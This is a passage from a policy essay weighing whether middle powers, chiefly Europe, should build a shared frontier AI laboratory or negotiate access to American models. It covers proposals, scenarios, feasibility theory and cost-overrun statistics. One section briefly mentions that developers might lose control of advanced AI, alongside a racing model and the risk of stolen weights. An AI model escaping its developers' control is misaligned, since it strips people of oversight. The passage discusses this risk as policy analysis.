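Abecassis and colleagues believe there is unmet demand for AI that businesses can control and rely on, especially in high-value industries. They expect countries with strong data protection and stable courts to be trusted suppliers.

The evidence from consumers is discouraging. Tan and colleagues report that Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, had less than 4% of the market in France, while ChatGPT had about 80% worldwide in July 2025. They see some success for national champions among business customers, the group the memo's argument concerns. But American companies can also make their products more reliable and promise to store data in Europe. A weaker model also makes more mistakes, so customers may find it less dependable even if its owner handles their data well.

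Abecassis and colleagues argue that even a partnership that fell short of the frontier would bring researchers home, produce useful datasets and lower the cost of AI for local firms. Leicht considers such a result worthless as an answer to the threat. The two sides disagree less than it appears, because Abecassis and colleagues also write that only models competitive with the frontier would free members from dependency and weakness. The lesser benefits are reasons to fund AI research in general, and a government could get them for far less money than the partnership would require.

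### A company or a laboratory

Tan and colleagues share the memo's aim but propose a business. Each country would nominate an existing organisation, such as Mistral, Cohere or Japan's RIKEN research institute, and these would combine into a "Public AI Company", as European aircraft makers did to form Airbus. The partners would build models together and sell them through one service, while each national organisation would adapt the models to its language and run them in its own country.

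The European Frontier AI Initiative is closer to a research institute. It was announced in October 2025 and launched at a Berlin summit the following month, according to the European Commission's *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI*. In *Frontier AI initiative*, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, supports the plan and sets out conditions for its success, including tight security and a board that can act without everyone's consent.

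| | Abecassis and colleagues | Tan and colleagues | European Frontier AI Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | A partnership of governments, with independent managers | A company formed from national firms and laboratories | A public-private non-profit |
| Product | General frontier models, probably licensed to members | Frontier models, sold through one shared service | Research on new and more reliable models, and spin-off companies |
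| Budget | No total; tens of billions of dollars for infrastructure | No total; about $150,000 of computing for a pilot | Undecided in February 2026 |
| Members | Middle powers, with full or partial membership | Middle powers worldwide, starting with two to four laboratories | France and Germany first, then other European and foreign partners |
| Openness of the models | The founders decide | Open models to begin with, plus a product that earns money | Sensitive research stays inside, if CFG has its way |

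Tan and colleagues think that ten people could build a first product in three months using existing open models, and that a $2 billion training run should wait until there is demand. This avoids asking finance ministers for a large sum in advance, but it postpones the hard part, which is reaching the frontier. A service that runs other people's open models is still behind it. In September 2025, Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* described the project as an idea its team was incubating.

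Leicht would also bring in the staff of companies like Mistral and Cohere, but would not keep the companies as they are. He argues that they have failed to get near the frontier and that the best researchers won't join what looks like a continuation of them. If he is right, letting every country keep its own champion, which makes the Airbus plan politically easy, would also make recruiting harder.

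The European initiative has the most official support and is the vaguest about money. Its sponsors promised that it would be the best-funded non-profit AI effort in the world. But on 6 February 2026, with the launch planned for that quarter, they had still not settled its funding, location or leadership, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*. None of the three proposals includes a total that a government could compare with Leicht's $500 billion.

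### Betting on a different method

A coalition that can't match American spending needs to get more from what it spends. Abecassis and colleagues cite DeepSeek and Mistral, whose models came close to the leading ones at lower cost, and suggest running many small experiments alongside a few large training runs. Leicht replies that the low costs quoted for Chinese models cover only the final run and exclude the experiments, the coding agents that speed up research, and the later stages of training, which have become much more expensive since 2025.

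The more radical hope is that today's method will reach its limits and another will replace it. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to develop AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. AMI Labs, founded by the French computer scientist Yann LeCun, works on "world models", systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change. The European initiative also lists world models among its early priorities.

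Germany is using public money to pursue the same idea. In July, SPRIND (2026), the country's agency for breakthrough innovation, chose ten teams from five European countries for a €125 million competition to create new AI laboratories. An earlier SPRIND announcement invited people who thought they could leapfrog the state of the art. Each team can receive up to €26.5 million, which would pay for only a small part of a conventional frontier training run, so the grants make sense as a way to test whether a new method works at small scale.

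Leicht calls such projects long shots because a new method may not exist, and if it does, it may not be good at the tasks that matter most. He also thinks a leading American developer would probably find it first, because it has more chips and more talented staff. But CFG argues that companies under pressure to release products have less incentive to explore unfamiliar approaches. That seems plausible for research with no early commercial use, but less so for a method that promised much cheaper training, since the companies with the largest computing bills would gain the most from it.

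If a European laboratory did find the method first, it would have to keep it secret long enough to build a lead. CFG therefore wants strong protection against espionage, but it also says that scientific freedom helps attract researchers, many of whom will want to publish. The research may also take too long. SPRIND wants its laboratories to compete with the United States and China over the coming decade, while Leicht expects American companies to deploy superintelligence before this kind of European research produces its first results.

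## The case against building one

Most critics of a coalition project accept that dependence on American AI is risky. Some think middle powers can secure the use of American models for far less than it would cost to build a rival. Others doubt that a country needs the most capable models. A third objection is that another frontier developer would make AI more dangerous for everyone, including the countries that funded the developer.

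### Trading sites and power for models

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (Schnitzer, Privitera and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for access. Its expert council includes the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion, the former EU competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager and Yoshua Bengio, who also put his name to the memo in favour of a coalition project. Contributors did not have to agree with the whole text. Schnitzer and colleagues want Europe to have guaranteed access to frontier AI, either by using foreign models or by developing its own. They concentrate on foreign models because they estimate that a European project would cost about €800 billion in its first three years. According to *Evropa a špičková AI* (Nič, 2026), a Czech commentary on the strategy, they consider a half-hearted attempt probably the worst option.

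They propose much the same deal that Leicht prefers and use his name for it, "compute for access". A European country would offer an AI company land, electricity and a fast permit for a data centre, and the company would guarantee local customers the same terms as its customers at home, including for restricted releases. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Mythos first to selected American partners, and the EU's cybersecurity agency had to negotiate for months to get even a promise of access.

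Nič explains that the host country could enforce the contract because the company would have tens of billions of euros' worth of equipment on European soil. A company that broke the contract would lose its cheap electricity and, in the extreme case, its chips, which the host would redirect to other users. This is a serious threat to a company thinking of cheating, but it does less against a government. Anthropic suspended its models in June because the US government ordered it to, and no penalty in a contract would have cancelled the order. Against such orders, the threat helps only if it makes the company lobby hard enough to prevent them. A host that seized the chips could run open-weight models on them, but probably not the company's closed ones.

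The plan is also large. Schnitzer and colleagues want Europe to have 15% of the world's AI compute by 2030, up from about 5%, as Stanciuc (2026) reported for the news site The Next Web. Because the target is a share, Europe will need about six times what it has now if the world total doubles by then. Schnitzer puts the requirement at 45 gigawatts of additional power and €1.3 trillion of investment, according to medianet's *Experten legen Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb vor* (2026). That is more than the estimate for building a frontier system. But Schnitzer expects much of the money to come from foreign investors, who would earn it back from customers. Taxpayers would carry far more of the risk in a frontier project, so access is cheaper for governments even though it needs more investment overall.

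RAND, an American research institute, gave the European Commission similar advice. It recommended "strategic indispensability", which means building infrastructure that AI companies need and using it to negotiate continued access to models. CFG's *The geopolitics of AGI* is less optimistic. It finds that Europe has useful bargaining power in theory, but that political sensitivities and its partners' fears about spreading powerful AI limit how Europe can use it.

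### Three ways a supplier can fail

Leicht argues that a whole economy can't safely rely on ordinary AI subscriptions, because AI companies are young and still change their prices, products and preferred markets. He wants governments to sign long-term framework agreements with developers. These would cover government use and set conditions for private firms' contracts. He sees OpenAI's Stargate agreements with individual countries as a start, but thinks most are too small to supply a national economy. A technology agreement between Britain and the United States came closest to what he wants but then stalled.

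He designs these agreements around three dangers. One is that a supplier may raise its prices or start selling foreigners a weaker version of its model. To be able to switch, a country should avoid data-centre contracts that tie it to one developer, and should build the software around a model so that the model can be replaced.

A supplier may also ration its service when computing power is short, because the company or its government wants the chips for something else. This is harder to prevent, since no country can stockpile AI capability like oil, and a supplier can always blame a shortage that the contract does not cover. Leicht recommends buying from data centres in several countries and keeping some capacity at home.

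For the worst case, a complete cutoff, he offers only ways to limit the damage: high-security data centres for defence and intelligence work, and a weaker model from a close ally as a fallback. He thinks a country that ran its whole economy on home-built AI as a precaution would go bankrupt before the emergency came. So even on his account, an access deal protects a country much better against a greedy supplier than against an American embargo.

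### What a country can offer

Chatham House, a London think tank, describes four pathways for middle powers. None of them involves matching the United States or China.

| Pathway | What the country does | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise | Dominates one part of the supply chain | The Netherlands, through the chip-equipment maker ASML | It has to guess which parts will matter, and keep the firms from being sold abroad |
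| Align | Commits to one superpower's technology | United Arab Emirates | The superpower may change its priorities |
| Share (or pool) | Invests and bargains together with other countries | European Union | Members must trust one another and keep to a common line |
| Hedge | Combines several foreign suppliers with its own systems in critical areas | Japan | It needs great technical skill and may make every supplier suspicious |

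Britain's experience with DeepMind shows how a country can lose a speciality. When Google bought the London laboratory in 2014 for more than $500 million, people saw the sale as a sign of confidence in British AI. Chatham House now considers it a major strategic loss and advises governments to give themselves the power to block such purchases.

The Emirates aligned themselves from a stronger position. They became the first foreign partner in OpenAI's Stargate programme, giving up full independence and using their capital and energy to obtain data centres and advanced models. Few middle powers have as much spare money and energy. Chatham House recommends that any country that aligns itself should write down the terms, keep staff who can evaluate foreign systems, and prepare a way out.

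The sharing pathway includes joint model development on the Airbus pattern, but Chatham House does not expect this to produce a frontier laboratory in Europe. It values pooling mainly as a defence, because a superpower finds it harder to isolate or coerce one member of a group. Access deals come up repeatedly. A specialised country would trade its speciality for long-term access, an aligned country would trade its loyalty, and a bloc would negotiate for all its members. In practice, the first three pathways differ mostly in what a country offers an American company or government.

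Brookings proposes what it calls modular sovereignty, in which middle powers would control the parts of AI that matter most to them and accept dependence for the rest. They would share large training runs, data centres and some research on general models, and each country's firms would build their own products on top. To create a market, governments would make binding promises to buy one another's systems for hospitals, power grids, railways and ports.

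Brookings presents this aim as modest but expects it to cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, in the same range as Leicht's $500 billion for a frontier system. The money would also pay for energy, chip production and installing AI in industry, so much of it would be useful even if the shared models were mediocre, a fallback that Leicht's project lacks. But a finance minister who rejects a frontier system over its price would have the same reason to reject this.

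### Joining an American-led project

A middle power could also try to join an American project. The closest existing arrangement is Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and chips to data centres and models. Brookings counts 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU, which joined in late June 2026 after France initially opposed it. Members get help against Chinese pressure on their supplies, but not joint ownership of a frontier model.

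Membership may also limit what countries can do elsewhere. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter telling governments that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The likely target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but the draft does not name China, and Brookings points out that the wording could also apply to a project among middle powers. The letter was undated, and Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. If the restriction became policy, a country that joined for access might have to give up the option of building.

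Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a closer partnership in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the US government to take charge of building superintelligence and wanted it to bring in democratic allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, which would contribute researchers and their parts of the chip supply chain. His model was the Quebec Agreement of 1943, under which Britain and the United States worked together on the atomic bomb.

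That precedent is not very reassuring for the junior partner. In 1946 Congress passed a law that ended the sharing of nuclear information, and Britain then built its own bomb. Joining an allied project would be better than buying access as a customer, because the ally's own engineers would learn how the system works, but it would still depend on later American governments honoring the agreement.

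### Why a deal might deepen dependence

Caffarra objects to access deals because they weaken the buyer's bargaining position. The party with more bargaining power gets the larger share of the gains, and that power depends on what each party could do without the other. Caffarra argues that a manufacturer that has rebuilt its production around one American model, running on one American cloud, can no longer walk away, so the supplier can demand more. A contract won't prevent this for long, because circumstances change and long-term terms are almost never enforceable.

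Caffarra also worries about the information the manufacturer gives away. To be useful, a model inside an industrial company has to take in the company's designs, trade secrets, customer contracts, prices and correspondence. The supplier promises that all this will stay on local machines, but Caffarra sees little reason to believe it. European companies took a similar risk when they built businesses on American search engines and app stores. They expected fair treatment because a search engine needs websites and an app store needs apps, but with two app stores and two million apps, neither store depended on any one developer.

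This is a strong argument against trading industrial integration for access, as Leicht's more recent proposal would have Europe do. It is weaker against trading sites and power for models, because there the AI company makes the sunk investment. The company can choose another country before construction, but once it has spent tens of billions of euros, it can't move the building or the grid connection, so the host's bargaining position improves. Economists call this an obsolescing bargain. The host's advantage doesn't last, because AI chips age quickly and the host will want the company to replace them.

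Leicht's advice to keep models interchangeable also answers part of the objection, because a factory that can move from Anthropic to Google in a week still has alternatives. But both companies have to obey the US government, so protection against an export ban requires a model from outside the United States. Caffarra points to open-weight models, especially Chinese ones, which European companies have begun to use widely. Whether they are a real alternative depends on how much worse off a country would be without frontier models.

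### The warning in *Europe 2031*

Much of the recent European argument about this concerns *Europe 2031* (Juijn, Petropoulos and colleagues, 2026), a fictional scenario published on 11 June 2026, the day before the American order. Its writers are AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors, and Leicht helped shape the story. They want readers to find it plausible enough to act on, though they do not offer it as a prediction.

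In the story, Europe responds to American power with slogans about sovereignty and plans that are far too small. Germany and France propose that critical public services use only European AI. In 2027 an open-weight model with the hacking abilities of Mythos sets off a wave of ransomware, and the organisations that end up paying are those that switched to weaker European systems. The United States and China then ban open-weight frontier models, which leaves Europe more dependent than before. By 2029 Washington is rationing AI by country, with most of Europe in the second tier. European firms fall behind, American companies buy up carmakers for their factories and data, and the EU starts to break up. In 2031 the White House demands control of ASML, and Europe must submit to Washington, turn to Beijing or accept isolation.

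Juijn and colleagues make five recommendations:

- build tens of gigawatts of data centres in Europe, together with American companies, in exchange for guaranteed access to frontier AI;
- form a small coalition of middle powers that uses its combined position in the supply chain to secure access or demand safer models;
- make it easier for firms to reorganise work around AI, while paying for retraining and income support;
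- expand Europe's strengths in robotics and industrial AI;
- offer voters an attractive picture of what AI could do for them.

Juijn and colleagues leave a European frontier laboratory off the list, and consider it unlikely that Europe can still compete in large language models, the general-purpose text models that make up most frontier AI. They therefore use the scenario to argue for access deals and bargaining power. In it, switching too early to weaker European systems makes the ransomware wave worse, but the later and larger losses come mainly from Europe's failure to build any leverage over Washington and Beijing.

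*Europe 2031: A Response* objects to making the case through a scenario. It argues that the scenario presents one danger and one set of remedies as the ones that matter, and that a gripping story makes the underlying value judgements hard to notice. In the ransomware episode, for instance, the organisations with European software suffer because the scenario assumes a large gap between European and American cyber defences. The episode illustrates the effects of such a gap but is not evidence that the gap will exist.

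### Useful models instead of the most powerful ones

In *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, a reply to *Europe 2031*, the technology writer Jo Caudron accepts that Europe cannot keep up and asks why it should want to. Caudron proposes that Europe compete instead to make the best use of AI. Caudron compares the most powerful model to a Ferrari in Paris. The Ferrari wins on a racetrack, but buses, cargo bikes and small electric cars move more people and goods around a city. In Caudron's view, last year's model likewise does most office work well enough, and the average user can hardly tell a company's cheapest model from its best.

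Bertin Martens made a related case in *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier?*, a 2024 policy brief for the Brussels think tank Bruegel. Martens doubted that public subsidies for computing would close the gap, because Europe lacked businesses with enough AI revenue to cover the cost of frontier models, and saw better prospects in applications. The brief came out before coding agents took over much of the work inside AI laboratories, so Martens could not consider the possibility that the leaders' models would help them pull further ahead.

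Caffarra bases the argument on Europe's industries. Europe's wealth comes from machinery, engineering, biotechnology and similar fields, and its companies have decades of knowledge and data that no American laboratory has. AI can make these industries more productive. The important decision is whose models they use and who owns the computers that run them. If open-weight models are good enough for this work, European firms can run them on European infrastructure and keep their data and the profits.

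Brookings supports part of this. Near-frontier Chinese open-weight models cost very little to obtain, which weakens the business case for spending heavily on another general model. For a hospital network or a power grid, it also matters who operates the system and under which country's law, and a somewhat weaker model may be acceptable if the operator is trustworthy. Japan is already working along these lines through Noetra, an initiative with 44 investors that is developing models for robots, factories and logistics.

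But Europe and Japan would face strong competition from China in industrial AI. China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and has about two million in operation, four and a half times as many as Japan. Brookings therefore advises against competing on price or scale. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so even a specialised programme can be vulnerable to American export controls.

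Caudron's comparison has another problem. A weaker AI system may become less useful when a rival gets a stronger one, whereas a slower car works as well as before when a neighbour buys a Ferrari. Cyber defence is one example, and Leicht adds that civil servants may have to deal with large numbers of AI-written applications, lawsuits and regulatory filings. Translation and routine office work do not involve this kind of competition, so Caudron can be right about most uses while Leicht is right about a few very important ones.

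Caudron replies to the most serious of these cases that no superpower could use AI as a military or economic weapon against others without bringing down the world order it depends on. That may deter an all-out attack, but it would hardly deter smaller acts of pressure, such as withholding the best version of a product until a trade dispute is settled in the superpower's favor. It would hardly deter criminals either, since they have no stake in that order.

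A country that uses open models also depends on the companies that publish them. Leicht doubts that Chinese companies will keep publishing their best work once other countries rely on it, and Nič writes that China is considering restrictions like the American ones. If the releases stopped, a country that relied on these models would fall behind gradually instead of losing access in a day. Caudron's position is safest for a government that can accept this and has identified the few tasks for which it would still need a better model.

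### What one more competitor would do

The safety objection applies even if a coalition could afford to build a frontier system and had good uses for it. Advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and its developers might lose control of it. Another developer could raise these risks by pushing other developers to hurry and by creating another place from which dangerous capabilities could leak.

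Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the first effect in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). In their model, each team *i* has a skill level *c*<sub>*i*</sub> and chooses a caution level *s*<sub>*i*</sub> between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c*<sub>*i*</sub> − *s*<sub>*i*</sub> wins. The probability that the world avoids a disaster is the winner's *s*<sub>*i*</sub>. Every team wants the winner to be careful but also wants to win, so it gives up some caution to improve its chances. Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams can increase the danger, particularly when taking risks helps a team more than skill does.

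A coalition that began years behind would put little pressure on the leaders, who already have each other and the Chinese companies to worry about. The pressure would grow as the coalition caught up, so the risk would be greatest if the project succeeded. By Leicht's standard, the project would be worth the money only in that case.

An example with invented percentages illustrates the second effect. Suppose that three companies hold the weights of frontier models and that each has a 10% chance of having them stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. A fourth developer with equally good security raises it to 34%. If the fourth has a 30% chance, because its staff and data centres are spread over many countries, the total is 49%. The coalition's security would therefore matter to people outside it. If the coalition published its weights,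 anyone could get them without stealing them, so the open models that Tan and colleagues want to start with become harder to justify as they approach the frontier.

Access deals have the same problem. American developers are short of sites and electricity, so a country that quickly provides both helps them train larger models sooner. Giving the leading laboratories several gigawatts might speed up the race more than adding a newcomer still learning to train its first large model. Anyone who opposes a coalition project on safety grounds should also have doubts about the largest access deals.

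### International limits or an American lead

Those who fear a race would prefer rules that bind everyone. In September 2026 the president of the European Commission called for slower, more deliberate development, as Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reported. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California had already drafted a much stricter proposal in 2025, in the form of a treaty. The United States and China would lead a group of countries that capped the computing anyone could use to train a model. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners used them.

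Middle powers could contribute a good deal to such a system, because chip production depends on their machines and materials. They also have no lead to lose, which makes it easier for them to propose limits. A coalition with $500 billion invested in reaching the frontier would find that harder, though it could offer to stop its own project if others accepted limits on theirs.

International limits are difficult to achieve because they need the agreement of the two countries that are ahead. *Ifo-Präsident hält KI-Verlangsamung für kaum umsetzbar* (2026) reports that Clemens Fuest, the president of Germany's Ifo economic institute, considers the call for a slowdown right but hardly workable. The day after von der Leyen's appeal, Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) also questioned whether Europe could bring one about. If international limits worked, they would address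 the danger better than any of the other proposals, but a country that relies on them alone has no other protection if negotiations fail.

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* argues that the United States needs a large lead over China to develop advanced AI safely. With such a lead, it could take time at the critical moment to make its systems safe, but if the two countries were level, neither could pause over a safety problem without falling behind. By this reasoning, a separate project among allies does harm even if its owners are careful, because it takes chips and researchers from the American effort and so reduces the American lead.

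That margin is now only months, and it is divided among competing companies, so a cautious American laboratory would lose ground to its American rivals first. Aschenbrenner expected a single government-led project to solve this problem. Such a project could slow down without losing ground to domestic competitors, but it would put the most powerful technology in the hands of one government, and middle powers learned in June how little that government might consult them.

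### A say over safety

Supporters of a coalition reply that its members already face the dangers of frontier AI but have no control over how companies develop it. A frontier system of their own would give them engineers who understand the technology first-hand and a place in negotiations about common rules. CFG also hopes that the European Frontier AI Initiative will invent models more reliable than today's, which other developers could copy.

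Europe already regulates AI, but its influence over American developers depends on their wanting to sell there. Daan Juijn, who co-wrote *Europe 2031*, explains in Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* that if computing power becomes very scarce, American companies will be able to sell all of theirs elsewhere and will have little reason to accept European rules.

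This is a good argument for having some kind of leverage. Juijn and colleagues would get it from data centres and the chip supply chain, and they too believe that a stronger Europe would make AI safer. A country can have some influence even without such leverage. Britain has no frontier developer of its own, but its AI Security Institute tests leading American models before their release. However, it relies on the companies' cooperation, which they or Washington could end.

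Ownership would be more dependable, since nobody could shut the coalition's engineers out of their own laboratory. The coalition could test safety methods at full scale, and if it stayed competitive while taking more care, other companies would find it harder to argue that caution would make them fall behind. But it would control only its own models, and would still need an agreement with Washington and Beijing to slow down or restrain the American and Chinese developers.

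## How claims of this kind are judged

Abecassis and colleagues write that a coalition can feasibly produce frontier AI models. Leicht writes that "none of this will happen". Both can be right, because a government may be able to do something that it will never attempt. Political philosophers have terms for this distinction.

### What "feasible" means

The philosophers Gilabert and Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Political Feasibility*, start from the idea that something is feasible if we could actually bring it about. They propose two tests, which Hamlin (2017) quotes in full in *Feasibility Four Ways*. The categorical test is whether a hard constraint, such as a law of nature, rules the plan out. The comparative test is how likely the plan is to succeed if the people concerned try, given the soft constraints. Soft constraints, such as economic conditions, institutions and culture, make success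 less likely but not impossible.

Some hard constraints are temporary. *Understanding Political Feasibility* (Lawford-Smith, 2012) gives the example of a construction project, which cannot use more money or workers than its managers could obtain by any means. Because TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, a coalition that insisted on European-made chips would face a hard constraint for some years. If the coalition were willing to buy American chips, US export policy would be a soft constraint, though possibly a severe one.

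Lawford-Smith expresses the comparative test as a conditional probability. The feasibility of an outcome *O* is

*F*(*O*) = *P*(*O* | *A*\*),

where *A*\* is whichever available action gives *O* its best chance. The formula assumes that someone takes that action, and leaves out how likely they are to take it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that governments launch a serious project and a 50% chance that such a project would reach the frontier. Its feasibility is then 50%, but the chance that a coalition ever builds a frontier model this way is only 2.5%. Leicht's prediction is mainly about the 5%, and the memo by Abecassis and colleagues is mainly about the 50%.

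Which number matters depends on what it is used for. Carey (2025) argues in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility* that people use feasibility judgements for several purposes, including choosing between options, predicting what will happen and assigning blame. A cabinet deciding whether to back the project needs the 50% figure, while a carmaker deciding whether to wait for a European model needs the 2.5% figure.

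Lawford-Smith doesn't count an agent's own reluctance as making an action infeasible, because otherwise people could escape an obligation just by not wanting to meet it. Expense doesn't make a plan infeasible either. Southwood points out in *The feasibility issue* that being extremely costly is different from being infeasible, and that a very costly option may still be the best one available. So the $500 billion price is a reason against the project, but it doesn't show that a coalition couldn't carry it out.

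Southwood gives a harder case, in which the swimmer Michael Phelps has such a severe phobia of jellyfish that he cannot bring himself to enter the water and save someone, though he would succeed easily if he did. Many people would say that the rescue is not feasible for him. A government that would lose its majority the day it proposed the spending is closer to Phelps than to a finance minister who dislikes large deficits and is merely unwilling.

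Other people's reluctance does count against feasibility. Lawford-Smith notes that Kim Jong-un could easily let North Koreans leave, whereas Australia could hardly take them in, because it would need Kim's consent. A single middle power, like Australia in this example, depends on the consent of others.

It is less clear how to treat the coalition as a whole, because it doesn't exist yet. Lawford-Smith describes a vineyard whose grapes will soon go bad. A fruit-pickers' union could save the harvest because it can coordinate its members, but a collection of people with no way of deciding together is not an agent. The EU resembles the union because it can adopt budgets and laws, but Europe, Canada, Japan and South Korea have no shared way of making such decisions. Southwood adds that even if each member of a group can do its part, that doesn't settle whether they can work together. The middle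 powers would therefore have to create the organisation before anyone could say with much confidence what it could do.

### Adding up the resources

Analysts usually judge a project like this with some combination of five tests. They add up the resources it needs, compare it with similar projects, look at the record of others who have tried, ask who would resist, and ask whether it would be ready in time.

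Adding up resources is the best way to find a missing one, but it can't show that the people who have them will turn them into a good model. Leicht points out that xAI, now part of SpaceXAI, has so much computing power that it rents some to Anthropic, yet it has struggled to compete at the frontier.

A total can also include the same resource twice. Hamlin calls actions "co-feasible" if an agent can do them all together. Europe could threaten to withhold its chipmaking equipment to keep getting Nvidia's chips, or use that equipment to bargain for access to American models. Leicht warns that the project would use up this leverage, so a government can't plan on doing both.

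The most common accounting error is to treat the cost of one training run as the whole cost, as people do when they cite DeepSeek's reported training cost. Abecassis and colleagues warn in a note that their figures cover one run and one cluster, and that a leading laboratory may pay for several of each in a year. A minister who read only their chart might budget $1.1 billion for 2026, leaving nothing for experiments, failed attempts or the next model.

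Another error is to treat the leader's computing capacity as fixed. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the largest site doubles every seven months, which implies growth of 2<sup>24/7</sup>, or almost elevenfold, in two years. If that trend continued, a coalition that took two years to match today's largest site would by then have less than a tenth of the leader's capacity.

The target is also hard to forecast. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading cluster will cost about $21 billion in 2028, but their notes cite a Cambridge researcher's range of $10–100 billion and Aschenbrenner's forecast of hundreds of billions. A coalition with $50 billion to spend on hardware would have more than enough if the $21 billion projection is right, but far too little if Aschenbrenner is.

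### Comparing with past projects

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked with a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members first estimated that they would need another 18 to 30 months. When asked how similar teams had fared, one member, an expert on curriculum development, recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

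Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells this story to explain reference class forecasting. Planners normally take an "inside view", working through the details of their own project. Flyvbjerg wants them to take an "outside view" in three steps:

1. Find a class of similar past projects.
2. Work out how their results were distributed.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

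Reference class forecasting corrects for optimism and for planners who deliberately understate costs to get a project approved. Flyvbjerg found that rail projects cost 45% more than forecast on average, and roads 20% more. *Reference class forecasting*, a 2025 research review by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, cites average overruns of 73% for information technology and 96% for dams.

Leicht's $500 billion estimate rises to about $725 billion when corrected by the rail figure, $865 billion by the IT figure and $980 billion by the dam figure. But these corrections are better suited to estimates by a project's supporters, because they were measured on estimates by people who wanted to build. Leicht is a sceptic with no motive to make the project look cheap, and he has already added a premium for inexperience.

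The choice of reference class largely determines the answer. A frontier project is partly a construction programme, and Leicht notes that Germany built liquefied gas terminals within ten months during the 2022 energy crisis. But it is also a research laboratory, a technology company and an international organisation, which have little in common with gas terminals. Cantarelli and colleagues note that a narrower class contains more similar projects but fewer of them, which makes the statistics less reliable. Flyvbjerg concedes that the right class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies, and that the method may miss outcomes with no precedent.

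Seeing one's project as unique is a known source of error, which *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) calls uniqueness bias. The paper reports that managers who see their projects this way perform significantly worse than others. People who work on AI might show this bias if they conclude that no past project is comparable.

Too much pessimism is also harmful. Cantarelli and colleagues cite a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, in which reference class forecasting would have stopped some bad dams but also some worth building, and would not have improved the projects' overall economic performance. Some researchers also attribute overruns mainly to complexity and honest error rather than bias.

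### Record, resistance and time

Attempts so far show what a given level of effort has produced. Leicht cites years of failure by middle powers to get near the frontier, but his essay's subtitle is "Real sovereign AI has never been tried". If so, we can learn little from those failures about what $500 billion could do. guywj makes the same point about the alternative, pooling bargaining power, which middle powers have never seriously tried either. The lack of serious attempts is better evidence about willingness than about ability.

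Asking who would resist matters more here than for a bridge or a dam, because an opponent can respond to the plan. For each essential input, an analyst can ask who could withhold it, by what legal or commercial means, and with what harm to themselves. The analyst can identify weak points this way, but can't predict whether a particular president will exploit them. The overrun statistics are also a limited guide here, since few railways have depended on supplies from a government that wanted them to fail.

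The test of time compares when a system would be ready with when a country would need it. Reaching the frontier within the two years Leicht allows wouldn't be enough, because he thinks doing so once helps for only about three months. The project then has to keep producing leading models, so a country needs to ask how long the coalition could keep paying as well as when it would reach the frontier.

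### Multiplying the odds

Each test leaves some uncertainty, and the uncertainties combine. Suppose that a project needs five things: money, chips, researchers, a coalition that stays together, and completion in time. If each has a 70% chance and they are independent, the chance of getting all five is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17,

or 17%. A plan can look promising at every step and still probably fail.

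But these conditions affect one another. Researchers are more likely to join a project that has money and chips, and governments are more likely to stay in one that has attracted good researchers. If the first condition has a 70% chance and each of the others has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have been met, the chance of meeting all five is 0.7 × 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or 46%. It can't exceed the first condition's 70%, however closely the conditions are linked. Success in one can also make another less likely. If early progress alarmed Washington into stopping chip sales, the chance of meeting all five could be below 17%.

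The method is easy to abuse. An analyst who splits the same project into ten conditions and gives each a 70% chance gets an overall chance of less than 3%, though the project hasn't changed. The calculation also ignores substitutes, such as renting chips abroad when a data centre is late, unless the analyst adds them.

The argument that the project is necessary also depends on several claims all being true: that frontier AI will be decisive, that Washington is unreliable, and that a model a few months behind would be inadequate. If each claim has a 70% chance of being true, and again assuming independence, the chance that all three are true is 34%. Someone who applies this arithmetic to the coalition's plans but not to the argument that it needs them will be too pessimistic about the plans or too confident in the argument.

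### Forecasts that affect the outcome

A forecast about a coalition can affect whether anyone joins it. Suppose that five governments would each join if they expected the other four to. If a respected analyst convinces each of them that the others will refuse, none joins and the forecast comes true. The same governments, with the same money and engineers, could have gone ahead if they had expected each other to join.

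guywj sees this risk in Leicht's essay, and it also applies to ambitious options that cost much less than a frontier project. Optimistic forecasts can also have an effect, as planners who understate costs know. Such forecasts may get a project started, but they can't supply chips or improve a weak model. An analyst can reduce the problem by estimating separately how likely governments are to join and how likely they are to succeed if they do.

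### Six precedents

Abecassis and colleagues cite CERN, Airbus, the fusion reactor ITER, the satellite organisation Intelsat and the Human Genome Project as models, but acknowledge that a coalition would have to adapt them considerably to move fast enough for AI. Critics tend to cite Concorde or Quaero instead.

| Project | Decision | Main result | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British atomic bomb | 1947 | First test, 1952 | Roughly £100 million by 1951 | Successful; American cooperation resumed in 1958 |
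| CERN | 1953 | Large accelerator, 1959 | Now over 1 billion Swiss francs a year | A world-leading physics laboratory |
| Concorde | 1962 | Passenger service, 1976 | Estimated at about £160 million; over £1 billion by 1976 | A technical success and commercial failure, retired in 2003 |
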